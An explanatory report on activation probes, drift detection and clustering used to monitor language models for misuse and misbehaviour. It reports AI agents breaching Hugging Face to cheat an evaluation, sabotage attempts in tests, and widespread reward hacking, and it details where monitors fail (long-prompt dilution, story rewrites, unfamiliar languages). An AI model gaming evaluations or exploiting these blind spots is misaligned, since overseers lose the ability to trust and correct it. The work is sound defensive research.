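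These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other requests on the same server affect the calculation. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared each group of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it. They averaged each token's log probability within each group, took the absolute difference, and averaged the differences over all the tokens. They reported a change only if this result met two conditions:

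- It was at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the previous 100 results.
- It was greater than 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7.

Hourly checks of 29 endpoints found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring. Even if every alarm was false, that is less than one false alarm per endpoint per year, which is very low for hourly checks. The rate could be this low because the prompt never changed, which removed all the variation that users normally introduce.

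The alarms were almost impossible to check. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. Nobody confirmed any of the 37 alarms, and there is no record of how many changes the method missed.

Laboratory tests provide better evidence of accuracy. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, for example by fine-tuning them slightly or removing some of their parameters. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Testing the models on 100 algebra questions gave an average of 0.878, and the margins of error overlapped. Hourly checks would cost $332 a year per endpoint with the algebra questions, compared with 14 cents with the researchers' method. The live system deliberately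 used a much stricter threshold than the laboratory tests, so it would have missed many of the smallest changes. It could also miss a gradual change, because it compared each day only with the day before.

An operator could do the same with the fixed prompts described earlier, running them every hour instead of only after a planned update. This would also reveal unplanned changes in the model or its software.

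### Where anomaly detection has worked

The most successful of these systems defined normal narrowly. Chauvin and colleagues compared a model's response to one letter with its recent responses to the same letter, and DenDrift compared each computer with its own past. A clusterer would therefore probably work better on an agent that processes the same kind of invoice every night than on a general assistant. The operator of a general assistant could compare each business customer's traffic with that customer's history, though small customers might not send enough requests for a reliable comparison.

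Review also took little work, mainly because alarms were rare. In the search-bar case, people had to explain one lasting change in two and a half months. Even if that took a week, it would be far less work than the 42 daily shifts estimated earlier for 10,000 alarms on single requests. This favours using a clusterer to detect changes across many requests and sending single unusual requests only to an automatic check.

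But the changes that people managed to explain were a pilot test and a change in data processing, not attacks. These systems are therefore better evidence that clustering can detect operational changes than that it can detect attackers, who can try to avoid detection by spreading requests over time or imitating ordinary users.

Reviewers also need enough context to explain an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alarms that are reliable and explainable, support an analyst's reasoning, include local context, and can be adapted to each organisation. An experiment by Moosmann and colleagues shows why context matters. All 12 analysts made the right decision about an alarm when the equipment database identified its source as a security scanner, and eight explained it correctly. For an alarm caused by developers' ordinary work, 11 made the right decision but only one could explain it.

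For a new activation cluster, the operator could show reviewers example requests, the number of accounts involved, the cluster's growth rate, and the nearest approved clusters. A list of recent launches, model updates and safety tests would help them rule out harmless causes.

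## Activation monitors already used on language models

Several AI developers already monitor activations at runtime, but they use probes trained on labelled examples rather than clustering. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the simplest kind of probe, a logistic regression on the activations at one layer. It gives each activation x a score w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from the labelled examples. Developers have since extended these probes to more layers and much longer texts, and they usually pass suspicious cases to a slower check.

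### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends. The training data combined attack prompts that security experts selected, conversations that gradually turned malicious, harmless questions about security, and ordinary traffic.

To save computation, the researchers left very long prompts out of the training data. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or among several code repositories. Similarly built harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token request has almost no effect on an average over that many tokens.

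| How the monitor combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only, from 20 scoring rules | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

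Learned weights help less than expected, probably because small weights on hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens still add up. Keeping only the highest scores avoids this problem but causes far more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the 10-token window as a compromise for further experiments. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions and 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. The 0.7% rate would mean 7,000 false alarms a day for the coding assistant. The researchers also warn that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

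To reduce these errors, they combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends all other prompts to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, so nearly all the expense comes from that 8%. All these error rates come from experiments, not from Gemini's live traffic.

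### Probes that also read the reply

A monitor that reads only the prompt can miss an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, also from January 2026, evaluates the prompt and reply together. Its probes read all the model's layers and check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research papers. When a probe flags an exchange, a language model checks it. The system did well against testers who tried to break it, but according to the review, cyberattacks are a harder subject than these weapons. Harmful requests about computer security closely resemble the everyday work of security professionals, so good results on weapons may not carry over.

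Such a probe is hard to train because one label often covers a whole exchange, while most tokens in a harmful exchange are harmless by themselves. Anthropic's training method therefore gives more weight to the tokens that already score highest. With weights proportional to e^score, if two tokens score 4 and 0, the first gets 98% of their combined weight and the second gets 2%. The probe can then learn from the few tokens that reveal the harm without having to treat the harmless ones as harmful.

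*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* uses a similar weighting but labels shorter passages. It presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe reads activations at every token and keeps a small running summary of the conversation, so each score also depends on earlier tokens. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters, compared with 501 billion in Beam.

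Reflection AI trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages, many of them from an automated attacker that tries to make an AI agent do harmful work. A language model divided each conversation into passages and worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each one. It left a passage unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. A monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text detected 72.7%. The probe probably had an advantage, because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. The test also counted only labelled passages, so it left out many of the ambiguous cases that a live monitor would have to judge.

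The probe reduced the model's throughput by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it ran on an additional GPU. Adding one GPU to a server with eight would increase the GPU count by 12.5%, unless several servers shared it.

In another test, the researchers replayed attacks that people had developed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell by about 93%, from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is a strong result against existing attacks, but attackers in a replay cannot adapt to the probe. The calculation also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the reply ended, even though the user might already have received something useful by then. In live use, the system could respond to an alarm on a request by steering the model towards a safe answer. If the model then refused, the probe's score should fall and the system could let the refusal through.

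The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that cover sensitive subjects and can stop two OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, partway through an unsafe answer. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm might therefore delay the answer only briefly.

OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards for computer security blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Stricter thresholds would also block more harmless requests, so this figure does not measure recall. The company acknowledged the inconvenience for legitimate users and let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

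### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

OpenAI also monitors its models inside the company, focusing on what agents might do rather than what users might ask for. It tightened this monitoring in August 2026, after hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, activation classifiers run on every token the model generates. When they flag something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards.

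The most serious alarms go straight to security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule favours safety when the evidence is unclear, but it can leave an agent running for up to 30 minutes. At the 47 tokens a second that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude, the agent could produce almost 85,000 tokens in that time.

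OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four automated layers the system had by October: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to their findings. The Japanese news site Gigazine reported that OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

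Good results on planted attacks don't show how much the monitors miss in ordinary use. An earlier OpenAI monitor, which read text, performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code. But according to SecurityBrief, the company could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in varied real traffic.

Probes can also check for reward hacking during training, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) took the average activation over simple, artificial code examples of cheating and subtracted the average over examples without it to get a direction associated with reward hacking. Activation probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed, and they also worked on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire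 sells monitoring tools, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

The company found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying solutions from memory, and a narrower definition would probably give lower rates. These high rates make detection look easier than it would be for rare misuse. At a base rate of 50%, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 98.9%, compared with 0.09% at the coding assistant's base rate. A clusterer that used such runs as its reference set would also treat cheating as normal.

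### How a second stage changes precision and cost

Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false positive rate of the first monitor, and let R₂ and F₂ be those of the second, measured only on requests that the first has flagged. If an alarm has to pass both stages,

precision = πR₁R₂ / (πR₁R₂ + (1 − π)F₁F₂)

where π is the base rate. The coding assistant's first stage catches 9 of its 10 harmful requests a day and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose a reviewing model then recognises 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 8.6 harmful requests and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 0.09% to 7.9%. At two minutes each, a person could check them all in under four hours, instead of the 42 daily shifts estimated earlier.

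The second false positive rate, F₂, is easy to underestimate because the harmless requests that reach this stage already look suspicious. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions. If F₂ were 14.1% in the example, precision would be only 0.6%, and about 1,400 false alarms would remain, which would take six people a full day to check. The second stage would still save a lot of work, but an operator who had measured F₂ on ordinary traffic would have expected only 30 false alarms.

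A second stage also makes a lower threshold in the first more practical. If harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising F₁ from 1% to 5% would increase the first stage's recall from 90% to 97.5%. The reviewing model would then read about 50,000 requests a day instead of 10,000. If it is as large as the main model and processes each request in full, its share of the computation rises from about 1% to 5%. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models. Most of this probably goes to the investigators, because probes take little computation.

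Sending a random 5% of unflagged requests to the second stage takes about as much compute as lowering the threshold but finds far fewer harmful ones. With F₁ at 1%, the first stage misses one harmful request a day. Random sampling would find one of these about every 20 days, while the lower threshold would find three every four days. But lowering the threshold helps only when the missed requests have fairly high scores. Random sampling can find a kind of harm that the probe scores as ordinary, and it gives the operator an unbiased estimate of how much the probe misses. The estimate would be rough here, since a month of sampling has a 21% chance of including none of the 30 missed requests.

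### What a clusterer could add

A clusterer could choose part of the unflagged sample. If the harmful requests that a probe missed were as easy to detect as those in Chen and colleagues' tests, reviewing the most unusual 5% would find about 5 to 14 times as many of them as reviewing a random 5%. They may be harder to detect, because requests that a probe scores as harmless may also lie close to normal traffic. New harmless requests could also fill the whole sample and make it worse than a random one, since Chen and colleagues found that such requests can score as more unusual than harmful ones.

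Taking a few requests from every new cluster may be safer than sampling at random. If a new cluster of 20 similar requests arrives in a day, a random 5% sample has a 36% chance of missing them all, while taking two from each new cluster would always include some. The operator should keep a separate random sample to estimate the miss rate. OpenAI has tested a related method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. LASER uses classifiers rather than clusters, but it supports the general idea of using a numerical method that needs little compute to choose what a more compute-intensive model reads.

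Grouping alarms would also save reviewers time. If the 10,000 daily alarms fell into 100 groups, reading five from each would take about 17 hours, instead of 333 hours to read them all. The evidence for grouping is better than for the other roles, although it comes from clustering text. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* used clusters of conversations to find campaigns spread over many accounts, and Fiddler's clusters helped people find the cause of a change in search traffic.

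A reviewer might dismiss a whole group after reading a few harmless examples. If one request in a group of 200 is harmful, a reviewer who reads five has only a 2.5% chance of seeing it. The operator could use groups to decide the order of review and to find campaigns, but still have a model check each alarm separately.

A clusterer could also warn that a probe is operating outside the range of its training data. A linear probe can't detect this from its own score, because moving an activation x any distance at a right angle to the weights w leaves the score unchanged: if u is the move, w·(x + u) + b = w·x + b. A Swahili request could get a very low score either because it is harmless or because the probe can't detect harm in Swahili. Google's combined system would let it through either way, since it accepts very low scores without consulting the language model. If the request were far from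 normal traffic, the clusterer could override that decision and send it to the language model.

Feng and colleagues' results with a guard model support this role. The false alarms they found on harmless Swahili conversations matter less when an alarm leads only to an automatic check. If 2% of the coding assistant's traffic were in a new language, the reviewing model would receive 20,000 extra requests a day until someone approved examples in that language for the reference set.

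The long prompts that Google's simplest probe failed on would be a good test for a streaming clusterer. The clusterer would be useful on these prompts only if it flagged the attacks that the probe missed. If it used only the last token's activations, it might classify a 900,000-token prompt as normal because the prompt ended with an ordinary question.

The last possible role is to suggest new probes. A reviewer who finds that a new cluster consists of harmful requests has a ready-made set of examples. The monitor can also produce a rough first probe without any stored activations, by subtracting the centre of a similar harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one:

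v = LS₁/N₁ − LS₂/N₂

Goodfire used the same calculation to find its reward-hacking direction, but it chose examples to isolate the behaviour. Two clusters of live traffic may differ in subject, language or length as well as harmfulness, and the new probe would detect those differences too. An engineer should therefore write harmless requests that match the harmful ones as closely as possible and check that the probe separates them.

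Clustering would also have to compete with simpler ways of finding new failures. OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a conversation went wrong, even when the users haven't noticed. This can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, and each one comes with a conversation that people can read. The method is less suited to detecting misuse, because a user who gets the harmful help they wanted has no reason to react badly.

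### Explaining a cluster to a reviewer

All four roles depend on someone understanding what a cluster contains. The operator can show reviewers example requests from the cluster. Requests nearest the centre show what is typical, those near the boundary show how much the cluster includes, and a random sample helps protect reviewers from being misled by either.

To check what its reward-hacking direction represented, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on a speed test rather than in normal use, and another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. An operator who can't read users' private text could interpret a cluster in a similar way, by running a public collection of text through the model and listing the passages whose activations are closest to the cluster's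 centre. This works only if the collection contains text similar to the users' text in that cluster.

Sparse-autoencoder features give a more direct description. The operator can calculate how often each feature is active in the cluster and in all traffic, then list those with the largest difference. If a feature for encoded text is active in 60% of the cluster's requests but only 1% of other requests, the reviewer can start by looking for encoded text. A feature's name may be wrong, though, because a person or a model has to guess it from examples.

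Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a sentence or two. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. A later edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes them as useful for generating hypotheses in pre-release audits, provided that people test those hypotheses another way, but says that interpreting even one activation takes a lot of compute.

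Describing clusters would take much less compute than describing individual requests. If 20 new clusters form each day, describing five members of each takes 100 descriptions, compared with a million to cover every request. The operator should describe actual members rather than the centre, because the centre is an average and may not resemble any activation the autoencoder has learned to describe.

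A fluent explanation can still be wrong, so the reviewer needs to test it. The operator could choose 20 requests that were not used to write the explanation, drawing each with equal probability from the cluster or its neighbours. Someone who has read only the explanation then tries to tell which requests came from the cluster. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the reader does no better than chance, the reviewer should go back to the requests themselves before approving the cluster.
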